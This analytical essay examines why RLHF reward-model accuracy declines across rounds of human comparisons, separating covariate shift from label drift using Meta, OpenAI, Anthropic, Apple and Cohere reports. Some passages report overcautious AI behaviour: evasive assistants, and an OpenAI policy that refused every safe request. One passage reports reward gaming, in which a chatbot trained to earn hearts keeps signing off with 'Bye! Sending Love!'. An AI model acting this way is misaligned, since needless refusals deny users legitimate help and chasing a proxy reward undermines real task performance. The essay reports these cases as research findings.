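Part of the difference must come from Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences. If, say, 30% of Meta's test comparisons had the weakest grade, leaving them out would raise the accuracy of Meta's model from 63.2% to about 66.8%, still five points below its accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons. Something else about Meta's comparisons also made them hard to predict. More similar responses are a good candidate, but longer conversations and less consistent raters would have the same effect.

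Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the model. If they are right, a fall in average accuracy caused by a growing share of near-ties may do little harm to training, though more near-ties also mean fewer clear pairs to learn from in each batch.

### The claim that accuracy degrades

Meta collected new comparisons before training each new policy because, as Touvron and colleagues put it, reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the reward model hasn't been trained on the latest kind of response. They cite earlier research for this. They do not report testing an old reward model on each later batch, so they give no rate of accuracy loss.

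The Llama 2 report includes a chart of rising reward model accuracy. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons available after each week. Larger models and more data generally gave higher accuracy, and accuracy was still improving at the end. Interconnects describes the chart as showing how accuracy "progresses over time".

This seems to contradict Anthropic's falling figures, but the two developers measured different things. Anthropic took one reward model and tested it on comparisons from different periods. Meta's chart compares reward models trained on different amounts of data. Both patterns can hold at once, as in this invented example:

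| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on an early batch | Accuracy on a late batch |
|---|---|---|
| Early comparisons only | 66% | 57% |
| All comparisons | 68% | 62% |

More data improves accuracy on both batches, raising the average from 61.5% to 65%, but every model is less accurate on the late batch. A developer who published only the average would report progress, while publishing only the final model's results would show a decline from 68% on the early batch to 62% on the late one.

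In this example, the old model loses nine points on the late batch, the sort of loss Meta warned about. New comparisons recover five of the nine. Those five points might reflect responses the old model had never seen, or labels that had changed since it was trained. The remaining four might reflect closer response pairs or less consistent raters, and label drift could contribute to either part.

If Meta used its pooled test set for the chart, the rise in accuracy may partly result from the degradation Meta describes. The earliest reward models would have been tested on comparisons from later weeks, including responses from policies that didn't exist yet. Adding later batches to the training data would raise accuracy because the models would then have been trained on responses like those.

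Meta later published a table of this kind for its social chatbots. In one type of comparison, Nie and colleagues report that reward models were about 56% to 62% accurate on batches collected after their training data, and 72% to 74% accurate once the training data included those batches. These results support the claim about degradation, though for a different product.

The Llama 2 team also had enough data to make such a table. With 1,000 test comparisons and accuracy near 63%, the standard error for one batch is about 1.5 percentage points. A difference between two batches would need to be around four points to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing the first seven batches with the last seven would lower that threshold to less than two points.

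### New raters, revised instructions and different vendors

Touvron and colleagues say the batches grew because Meta took on more raters and the raters got faster with practice. The last batch was 45 times as large as the first. Even if practice had tripled each rater's speed, Meta would have needed about fifteen times as many raters working the same hours. In that case, at least fourteen of every fifteen raters in the last week would not have been there in the first.

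Early and late labels could therefore differ because different people gave them. Raters also wrote the prompts, so new raters would have brought new topics and new ways of asking, and a change of workforce could cause covariate shift and label drift together. Practice could have made the labels better or worse, since someone who labels faster may be more skilled or less careful.

Meta tried to hire people with similar judgement. Applicants for its various labelling tasks had to pass four tests. One had 42 questions about sensitive topics, which involved both ranking and writing answers, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In another, applicants graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered, and had to match the team on more than 26. The other two covered language skills and writing responses. This screening should have limited the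 drift caused by hiring, but applicants could disagree with the team on four of the 31 questions and still pass, so that test may reveal little about how they judged close pairs, where raters differ most.

Meta could also have used the 31 test questions as a small anchor set by giving them to its working raters every few weeks, but Touvron and colleagues describe using the test only to select raters.

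Meta also "iteratively refined and revised" its safety guidelines for raters as the team identified new risks. A response that raters considered safe in an early week might have broken a rule by a later one, and a careful rater would then have chosen differently between the same two responses. Labels could therefore drift even if no one's preferences changed. Touvron and colleagues don't describe similar revisions to the helpfulness guidelines.

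Meta also excluded every safety comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. This may have removed some evidence of drift. If raters had grown impatient with cautious refusals and started choosing riskier answers, many of those choices would be missing from the data.

A change in each vendor's share of the work could also look like drift if vendors differed in which answers they preferred. Touvron and colleagues found that models performed "markedly" differently depending on which company or platform had supplied the human-written example answers for the first stage of training. That finding was not about comparisons, but vendors that differed so much in the answers they supplied may have differed in their choices too.

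Meta had one check that didn't depend on its own raters. It worried that policies trained against its reward models might drift away from what people want, so it also scored them with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. The two sets of scores had not diverged when the report came out. If Meta's raters had developed very different tastes from the people who labeled the public data, the policies trained on their choices should have begun to score worse on the general model. Small changes in taste would not have shown up this way, particularly while the policies were improving quickly by almost any standard.

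## What other developers report about rounds and older data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all described training each new reward model on every comparison collected so far, including old ones. When developers favor recent data, they usually do so for training the policy, and they say this is because new data look more like the current policy's output. None says that raters' old choices are out of date. It is hard to check whether they are. Of ten reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Apple, Cohere and Google published between 2020 and 2026, only two seem to give reward-model accuracy by round: Anthropic's, and one from Meta on its social chatbots. None of the ten seems to describe having people judge old comparisons again.

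### OpenAI's check for labeler drift

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In an earlier project, labels had arrived continuously while the model trained, and the resulting summaries pleased the labelers more than the researchers. So OpenAI began sending labelers large batches and retraining on all the labels collected so far. It answered labelers' questions in a chat room and drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's comparisons from a shared pool to see where people disagreed. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

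Stiennon and colleagues also worried about what they called labeler drift, a gradual shift in labelers' criteria as new people joined and others gained experience. To check for it, they had labelers in most batches compare summaries from a supervised baseline (a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries) with summaries written by the posts' authors. A shift in criteria might have changed how often labelers preferred the baseline, but that rate stayed about the same, within noise.

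Among the ten reports, this check comes closest to an anchor set, but it kept only the sources of the summaries fixed, not the pairs themselves. Even the sources may have changed a little. The training data include comparisons of four successive baselines with the authors' summaries, and if the check switched between baselines, an improvement in the model could have hidden a change in the labelers. A single percentage can also stay level while labelers become stricter about accuracy and more lenient about missing details. Still, the result is some evidence that labelers' overall taste held steady.

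Meanwhile the comparisons were getting harder. None of the labels behind OpenAI's first reward model involved an RLHF policy. For the last one, OpenAI added about 17,600 labels, and in roughly half of these both summaries came from the same RLHF policy. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on pairs like that, compared with about 80% when one summary came from the baseline and the other from the post's author. Those were the same researchers judging by the same standards, so a reward model could easily have scored lower on the later labels without any drift. (When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, agreement reached about 95%, which suggests that many disagreements came from missed details rather than firm differences in taste.)

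### Old comparisons for the reward model, recent ones for the policy

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training. In each round, raters compared responses from two different models, graded how much better the chosen response was, and could edit that response to improve it. Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far. The reward model then picked the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta trained the next policy to imitate the ones it picked.

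Meta then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons, making chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a reward model. For this step, Meta relied mainly on the most recent batches. Meta says these came from the best models of earlier rounds and so were closer to what the policy in training would write.

That is an argument about covariate shift, and it fits Meta's decision to keep the older data in the reward model's training. If Meta had thought the old choices were wrong, it would have had reason to drop them there too. An old comparison can be correct and still be of little use for DPO. Suppose the first policy often invented citations and the current one almost never does. A comparison in which the rater rejected an invented citation would teach the current policy to avoid something it already rarely does. The reward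 model can still learn from that comparison, because it may have to score invented citations if a later policy starts producing them again.

Whatever Meta's reason, using recent batches would also protect DPO from outdated labels. The reward model lacks this protection, and it is used to select the responses that the next policy is trained on. If raters liked long apologies in the first round but disliked them by the sixth, the reward model would learn a mixture of both preferences, and some of the old preference would carry over to the final policy.

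Meta also filtered the comparisons, keeping only those in which the rater called the chosen response "significantly better" or "better". If response pairs became closer in quality over time, this filter would have removed more of the later comparisons. In the invented example used for Llama 2, 60% of comparisons in an early batch and 35% in a late batch had one of these two grades. If each batch had 100,000 comparisons, the filter would leave 60,000 early ones and 35,000 late ones, so a reward model trained on the remaining data would learn more from the early comparisons.

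The filter also means that a rater who grows reluctant to call anything "better" will contribute fewer comparisons to training, even if they would pick the same responses as before. Meta dropped the margin it had used for Llama 2 because the margin helped less as the dataset grew.

Discarding near-ties may not be a good idea. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. They had about 65,000 comparisons, far fewer than Meta, so losing some may have done more harm.

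Apple refreshes its data in a similar way. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, its first report on the models behind its AI features, describes a "model committee" assembled for each batch from the most promising new models and the best ones from earlier rounds. Raters compare the committee's responses, and Apple updates the reward model after every batch. Because earlier models stay on the committee, each new batch includes some responses of the old type. A developer could use these to look for drift, much as OpenAI did with its baseline, but Apple doesn't describe doing so. The follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), says graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of a random sample of comparisons, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. It gives only this one figure, so readers can't tell whether disagreement was rising.

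Fresh data can help even when no labels are involved, as it did in one Meta experiment. Nie and colleagues trained two social chatbot policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Meta then tested both on live users. The policy trained on newer prompts did 10.6% better on a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbots, and 1.6% better on a measure of how regularly people used them. Only the prompts differed, so a change in raters' preferences cannot explain the gain. A developer who saw a similar gain from replacing old comparisons with new ones could easily conclude that the old labels were out of date, even if only the prompts and responses were.

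Lambert notes that developers widely assume they need comparisons from the current model, but that this need is "not well documented". They often settle for comparisons from the same family of models. Outsiders have little data to test the assumption. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected.

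### Accuracy by batch in Meta's social chatbots

Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons available at the time, and tested every model on all four batches. In "static" comparisons, raters judged the last response in a finished conversation. In "interactive" comparisons, they chatted with an AI character and judged its responses at each turn.

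The table below compares two reward models on each batch. "Before" is the accuracy of the last reward model trained without that batch, and "final" is the accuracy of the December model, trained on all four batches.

| Batch (2024) | Static, before | Static, final | Interactive, before | Interactive, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | – | 74.2% | – | 64.4% |
| October 18 | 57.2% | 73.5% | 50.3% | 63.1% |
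| November 18 | 55.7% | 75.4% | 51.0% | 64.8% |
| December 29 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The final model was about equally accurate on all four static batches, and slightly more accurate on the last interactive batch than on the first. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, one reward model did worse on each later set. Three months may have been too short for the chatbots to improve much. Meta also drew some responses from a pool of different policies and produced others by having a model rewrite a response according to expert instructions. The two responses in a pair therefore didn't necessarily become more alike as the newest policy improved.

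The "before" columns are more troubling because a reward model trained on the September and October comparisons was right on about 51% of November's interactive ones, barely better than guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the conversations, which they think affects interactive chats more because those are less predictable. But label drift could produce the same result. If the raters or their instructions had changed between October and November, a reward model would also have to be trained on November's labels to predict November's choices.

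Nie and colleagues argue that the labels stayed consistent, because training on later batches did not make the reward models noticeably worse on earlier ones. Accuracy on the September batch rose between the first model and the last, from 72.5% to 74.2% for static comparisons and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. If December's raters had wanted the opposite of what September's raters wanted, training on December's labels should have made September's harder to predict. Nie and colleagues credit the consistency to rater guidelines that Meta changed as little as possible, although it revised them at one point after a version of the chatbot overused emojis.

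This is evidence against a large reversal in what raters wanted, but a smaller one is still possible. A reward model could learn two conflicting standards if it could distinguish the batches by their responses. That might have been possible because each version of the chatbot had its own habits, such as how often it used emojis. The reward model could then favor playful answers among responses that looked like September's and restrained ones among those that looked like December's, and its accuracy would stay high on both. To rule this out, Meta would have had to have December's raters relabel September's comparisons.

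Another experiment in the same report suggests that accuracy by batch can miss real changes. Three raters judged each response pair, and Nie and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy before and after training it on the results. When they tested it against one rater's choice per pair, picked at random, accuracy barely changed, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, depending on how they prepared the training data. On pairs where all three raters agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The raters' inconsistent choices had hidden this improvement in the first test, and they could hide a deterioration between rounds in the same way.

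### Relabelling by machine and learning from users

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, relabels existing comparisons using reward models instead of people. According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere first trains its reward model on about 4 million "lower quality" comparisons, relabelled by several other reward models together. It then trains on about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, whose labels come from the strength of human preferences or from groups of models. If the models' label contradicts the human one, Cohere moves the comparison to the lower-quality set. Cohere also keeps reliable ties and trains the reward model to give both responses the same score, so the reward model learns from some near-equal pairs like those Meta discarded.

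Cohere sorts comparisons by quality and doesn't say that older ones are worse. Its method should make the labels more consistent, but it could also erase evidence of drift. If raters' standards had recently changed, reward models trained mostly on earlier choices would often disagree with the newest ones. The newest comparisons would then be the most likely to end up in the lower-quality set, where the models' labels would replace the raters'.

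Some developers now say less about human comparisons and more about other sources of reward. The account of post-training in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a model family, emphasizes rewards that a computer can verify and rewards that other models generate, and doesn't describe rounds of human comparisons.

Meta has also tried learning directly from users, who receive no guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers used the reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with how much that version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests.

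So users seem to have kept rewarding the same sort of response from one version to the next. However, each live test compared versions over the same period, so if users had started giving half as many hearts, the rate would have fallen for both versions and the comparison would have looked much the same. These were also past tests of ten versions, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. When Han and colleagues did train policies to earn them, the one trained hardest received 28% more. They warn that training even harder for hearts can produce a chatbot that keeps signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

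### Reproductions with a fixed judge

Academic and open-source groups can rarely afford new human comparisons in every round. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a detailed recipe for iterated RLHF without this expense. They trained a preference model on public datasets, used it instead of raters to compare responses, and added each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones.

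This setup cannot show label drift, because the judge never changes. Given the same prompt and two responses, it assigns the same probability to each choice in the last round as in the first. The same is true of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Keeping every old comparison may work well in such experiments, but that doesn't show whether human choices from two years ago are still valid. These setups can isolate covariate shift, because with a fixed judge, any loss in a reward model's accuracy from one round to the next must come from the prompts or responses.

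A fixed judge also applies the same raters' standards in every round, however long ago those raters made the choices that trained it. One of the training sets Dong and colleagues used combined Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's summarization data and other datasets, so a group that adopts a judge trained on that mixture would be using those raters' standards.

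## When the instructions or the raters change

Developers sometimes report that they gave raters new instructions or brought in new raters. If the labels then shift, the likely cause is the new instructions or raters, not a change in any rater's preferences. Anthropic sent its workers a Slack message and Meta revised its safety guidelines, but neither company reported how the change affected the labels. Other projects give more detail.

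### Two orders of priority in one project

InstructGPT was an early family of assistants that OpenAI trained from its language model GPT-3 using RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the instructions to InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters "evolved over the course of the project". OpenAI rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages and changed which features of a response raters recorded. At first, raters marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". This took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content.

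OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and one response writes a convincing note while the other politely declines. A rater who follows the instructions would choose the note when labelling training data and the refusal in the final evaluation.

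As an exception, the evaluation instructions let a response win on helpfulness if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Labels should therefore differ between the two stages only where the aims clearly conflict. Raters marked about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as sensitive, but helpfulness can conflict with truthfulness on ordinary prompts too.

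The same team did the rating in both stages, and OpenAI's aims didn't change between them. Someone who mistook the stages for consecutive rounds would wrongly conclude that the raters had become more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues say that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about", but they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

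### What a change of raters can do

OpenAI also tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters whose choices they weren't trained on. It split its raters into five groups and held out each group in turn for testing, training reward models on the other four. The reward models were 72.4% accurate on raters who had supplied training data and 69.6% accurate on the held-out raters.

This 2.8-point gap is a fairly clean measure of the effect of turnover alone. All the raters worked on the same project and had passed the same screening, and both figures come from the same reward models, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. If a developer replaced its whole workforce with similar people, an old reward model might lose about three points of accuracy in predicting raters' choices. If it replaced half, the loss would be about 1.4 points.

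Both are small compared with some of the losses developers have reported. In Meta's social chatbot data, reward models that hadn't been trained on a batch were 12 to 20 points less accurate on it than the final model. Anthropic's seven-point fall was also larger, even though its reward model had already been trained on labels from some of the later workers. Turnover among similar raters probably can't explain either result by itself.

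Switching to very different raters, such as from general crowdworkers to lawyers or programmers, could produce a larger gap. OpenAI's screening test measured how well applicants' rankings agreed with those of its researchers, which would have made the five groups more alike.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors, without screening them, and used none of their labels for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. This suggests that judgments of large quality differences hold when the raters change, but it is weak evidence about close pairs. The new raters also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training raters. If the two groups judged similar pairs, changing the raters can make labels easier to predict as well as harder.

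### Anthropic's instruction against evasive answers

After its first report on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic changed its instructions to raters. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* that the first project had asked only for the more harmless response. An answer like "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the labels tended to favor it. The resulting assistant was often evasive, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

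In the new project's tests, Anthropic told raters to choose the more thoughtful and transparent response over the evasive one when both were about equally harmless. This instruction applied only to tests. For comparison with its new method, Anthropic trained some policies on human labels collected under the old instructions. Some of these policies learned only from helpfulness comparisons, and others from both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

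In the first report, the policy trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons had a much higher harmlessness score than the helpfulness-only policy. The gap was far smaller under the new instruction. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues believe that penalizing evasiveness raised the helpfulness-only policy's score and lowered the other policy's.

But the raters and the policies had also changed. Anthropic had recruited most of its earlier raters through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, while the new tests used workers from Surge AI. The new policies were trained from an improved language model by a slightly different procedure. Any of these changes could explain the smaller gap.

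A single training run provides better evidence. Late in training, the harmlessness scores of the policy trained on both kinds of comparison began to fall. Anthropic suspects that the policy was becoming more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this. Meanwhile, a separate model's estimates of the policy's harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, were also falling. That scale measured how far someone had succeeded in getting a harmful answer, so it didn't penalize evasion. The policy was apparently getting better at what the old labels rewarded, which the new instruction treated as a fault.

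Anthropic could have measured the effect of the instruction change directly by having the Surge AI workers judge the same pairs under both versions. It collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons for the project's tests, and having workers judge a few hundred of them twice would probably have been enough.

### Gaps in the instructions

Raters also have to decide what to do when the instructions don't cover a case. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. When ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Once a developer adds a sentence about this to the instructions, the same raters should choose differently. Their old labels are then wrong by a standard the developer already had but hadn't written down.

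Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits in which researchers check a sample of labels for gaps like this and send raters new instructions if necessary. This should improve the labels, but labels from the first and tenth weeks may then follow noticeably different rules, with no single date on which the standard changed.

Instructions about which responses to collect can matter as much as instructions about how to judge them. For its safety data, OpenAI asked raters to generate four varied responses to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. It didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have an unnecessary refusal among their responses for raters to score low. Only a third did, so the reward model was trained on three times as many refusals with high scores as with low ones. The first policy trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, even though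 safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

The problem was the selection of responses, and each of the raters' scores could have been correct, even if the policy's behavior suggested that they had become far too cautious. OpenAI fixed the problem by replacing some responses to safe prompts with refusals from a list of about 50, without needing to change how the raters judged responses.

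OpenAI trained a language model using a reward model built on outdated safety data, and it refused many safe requests. The researchers then added rewards from another language model that checks each response against short written rules, which OpenAI can rewrite when its safety policy changes. Mu and colleagues report that this cut unnecessary refusals by 10% and improved safety. The result is consistent with the idea that old safety labels can hold a model to an old standard, but the old dataset may also have had other faults, such as a poor mix of examples.

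### The same pair under an old and a new guideline

In 2025, OpenAI made a larger change to its policy on refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the old policy on illicit behavior was based mainly on the user's request. The model had to refuse if the request asked for advice on wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The new policy is based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. OpenAI used this approach, which it calls safe completion, to train GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

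For example, raters might compare two responses to a user who asks which methods car thieves find most effective. Response A apologizes and declines in one sentence. Response B says in general terms that thieves look for unlocked cars and exploit keyless entry. It gives no instructions and ends with advice on protecting a car.

| Guideline | Flat refusal (A) | Careful partial answer (B) | Preferred |
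|---|---|---|---|
| Old: scale of 1 to 7 | 7 | 6 or lower | A |
| New: scale of 1 to 4 | 1 | 3 | B |

The old scores follow the example rules from Mu and colleagues. When a request calls for refusal, a short apology and a statement of inability earn a 7, and each undesirable quality, such as extra content, takes off a point. Disallowed content lowers the score to 1, so a strict rater might have given B the lowest possible mark. The new scores follow the helpfulness scale of Yuan and colleagues, which applies only to safe responses. On it, a flat refusal scores 1 and a useful partial answer scores 3. OpenAI published the first set of rules as a simplified example and used the second scale with an AI grader, so these scores are not real labels from two rounds, but they show how one careful rater could reverse a choice without any change in their own preferences.

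A few reversals like this can noticeably lower accuracy. Imagine that 5% of comparisons in each round are of this type, and that a reward model trained before the change always favors the refusal. It is right about all of them in the old round and wrong about all of them in the new one. If it is right about 70% of the other comparisons in both rounds, its overall accuracy is

old round: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 100 = 71.5%

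new round: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 0 = 66.5%.

A new rule that affects one comparison in twenty lowers accuracy by five points. Raters who understand the rule would still agree with one another as often as before. If accuracy fell because responses had become closer in quality, agreement would fall too. A developer who has several people judge each pair could therefore use agreement to help tell these causes apart.

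If the developer kept the old comparisons, new ones would correct the reward model only gradually. With 800 old labels favoring refusals and 200 new ones favoring partial answers, the average penalty is lowest when the reward model gives the refusal an 80% chance of winning. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that puts the refusal's reward about 1.4 above the partial answer's, so the policy would still learn to refuse. Unless the reward model could tell the rounds apart, it would score the partial answer higher only when new labels outnumbered old ones.

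In this case, the developer knows which rule changed and could reverse many of the old labels without asking raters again. Someone would still have to check that each partial answer stayed within the new limits, because a response that explained how to defeat a particular car's lock should lose under both guidelines.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that safety training lags behind policy changes because developers must first turn each new policy into data. Training only on the new data can make a model forget what it learned before, while retraining on everything is expensive. The paper proposes training models directly from the written policy instead.

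### Standards that developers keep revising

OpenAI publishes its intended model behavior in the Model Spec. The first version came out in May 2024, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major update the following year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four more revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. For each revision, the last column below gives an invented example of a pair it might affect.

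| Revision | Main change | A choice it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Adopts safe completion as the refusal style | A flat refusal or a safe, general answer |
| October 27, 2025 | Covers signs of delusion and mania; discourages emotional reliance on the assistant | A reply that invites a lonely user to keep confiding in it or one that suggests calling a friend |
| December 18, 2025 | Adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Joining a teenager's violent role-play or declining |
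| August 18, 2026 | Clarifies how to handle false premises; removes outdated guidance | Going along with a mistaken assumption or questioning it |

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists another revision on October 29, 2026. A comparison from August 2025 would predate all five.

Many revisions to the instructions leave old labels as valid as before. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Newer models learn to do this without being told. Removing the advice gives raters no reason to prefer an answer without the work.

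The Model Spec's dates don't show when raters' instructions changed. OpenAI calls the spec "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it to describe behavior up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind the spec, and raters may work from more detailed internal policies.

A changing standard also complicates comparisons between models. OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec and found that newer ones complied better. It believes most of this improvement is real, but a small part comes from "measuring older models against more recent policies". Anthropic's 2022 tests had a similar problem because they used a new instruction to evaluate models trained on old labels.

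Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays "a crucial role" in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it both to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. When an AI model ranks the responses, it takes the rater's place and the constitution serves as the guidelines.

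Anthropic had already used this method for harmlessness in 2022, partly so that it could change the objective without collecting new human labels. A language model labelled 182,831 comparisons, each time following one of 16 written principles picked at random. The first policies could be harsh toward users, so Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and they say this seemed to help.

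With AI labelling, a developer that revises its principles can have a model relabel every stored comparison, which would take human raters months. But developers also replace their AI raters with newer models, which is a kind of rater turnover. Mu and colleagues point out that a general instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves a lot open to interpretation by the judging model. Azar describes Anthropic's 2026 constitution as moving from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles. Two generations of Claude might therefore rank the same pair differently under the same constitution.

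### What a new guideline says about preferences

A rule change can make an old label out of date even if no rater's preferences have changed, because the developer now wants the other response to win. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep updating language models, says that in these conditions "the alignment target itself drifts". It describes a general approach that fits the model to current preferences while penalizing departures from earlier behavior. The penalty protects behavior that the new guideline doesn't address, but it also discourages the changes the developer intended.

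It isn't always clear that the developer's aims have changed. OpenAI never wanted raters to recommend a useless phone number. Anthropic asked for harmlessness, saw that this produced evasive answers, and then added a condition. Safe completion looks more like a real change of policy, but Yuan and colleagues present it as a response to better models. They say refusing outright was appropriate for early models such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, while newer ones can handle more nuance. OpenAI may have wanted all along to help people without enabling harm, and found a better way to do it as models improved.

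The new policy also seems closer to what people choose when they haven't been told the rules. OpenAI randomly selected 2,000 prompts from a pool of safety-related ChatGPT requests, which ranged from harmless to malicious, and had three to five people judge each pair of responses without showing them its policy. In one experiment, the two models differed only in their safety training. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. When asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together, they preferred the safe-completion model more often.

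People may have felt the same way in 2023. If so, the old labels reflected an instruction that many raters wouldn't have chosen for themselves, and the new guideline brought the labels closer to preferences that hadn't changed. We would need a similar test from 2023 to know.

A real change in public taste could also reach the labels through the instructions. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, and it wrote in its release notes that a March 2026 update to ChatGPT's tone "directly reflects user feedback". If users grew tired of a certain style and the developer told raters to mark it down, the labels would change because of the new instruction. A study that held the instructions fixed to isolate changes in raters' preferences would miss this change in users' taste.

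## Calculations and simulations in which preferences stay fixed

Calculations and simulations can hold preferences fixed while the policy improves, which a developer can't do with its raters. If reward-model accuracy still falls when preferences are fixed, then a fall in real data is weak evidence that the raters' preferences have changed. Simple calculations can produce a fall as large as Anthropic's, from 74% to 67%, either without any change in preferences or from changed labels alone.

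### Splitting a fall in accuracy into two parts

Suppose a developer tests one reward model on two rounds of comparisons. Its accuracy depends on which pairs the raters saw and on how they labelled them. Let P₁ and P₂ be the mix of pairs in each round. Let L₁ and L₂ be the labelling in each round, meaning the probability that a rater would choose the first response in any given pair. A(P₁, L₁) is then the average, over the pairs in round one, of the chance that a round-one rater agrees with the reward model. The change in accuracy has two parts:

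A(P₂, L₂) − A(P₁, L₁) = [A(P₂, L₁) − A(P₁, L₁)] + [A(P₂, L₂) − A(P₂, L₁)]

The first bracket measures covariate shift, because it changes the pairs while keeping the old labelling, and the second measures label drift, because it changes the labelling while keeping the new pairs.

Both brackets contain A(P₂, L₁), the accuracy the reward model would have had if round-one raters had judged round-two pairs. For the film predictor, measuring this would have meant asking Maria in January to choose between June's films. Nobody did, and the records are consistent with almost any value for this accuracy. Suppose the measured accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. If the missing value were 67%, the change in pairs would account for the whole fall, and if it were 74%, the change in labelling would. It could also be 60%, if the new pairs were much harder but raters had become more consistent.

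A developer can't find out how earlier raters would have labeled new pairs at the time, but it can show old pairs to today's raters. That gives A(P₁, L₂), which splits the fall in agreement in the other order. In this invented example, the reward model at first agrees with raters on 85% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. Clear pairs then drop from 60% of the total to 40%, and agreement on them drops to 80%.

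| | Old labelling | New labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs | 73% | 70% |
| New pairs | 67% | 65% |

Ordinary records contain only the 73% and the 65%. Relabelling the old pairs also gives the 70%, which shows that label drift lowered the figure for those pairs by three points. It lowered the figure for the new pairs by only two points, because fewer of them were clear. The size of the effect therefore depends on the pairs, and a developer who reports it should say which pairs it applies to.

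Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to estimate, without relabelling anything, how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in how labels relate to inputs. In one of their examples, a model that predicts who has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard to predict in either state, or people with the same demographics may be employed at different rates there.

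A second model learns to predict which state each person comes from. People whose state it can't predict resemble people in both states, so they get the most weight. The difference between the job model's errors on these people in the two states measures how much of its fall in performance comes from labelling. The rest comes from differences between the states' populations.

A developer could try this on two rounds of comparisons, but the second model might identify each pair's round too easily. Each new policy has its own habits of length, formatting and tone. If these always reveal the round, the two rounds have no common pairs to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the usual measure of a change in labelling has no definite value when one data set contains kinds of input that the other lacks. The paper's remedy is to match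 old inputs with nearby new ones and compare their labels, which always produces an answer. But similar inputs can deserve different labels, so some of the labelling change this method measures may come from differences between the inputs.

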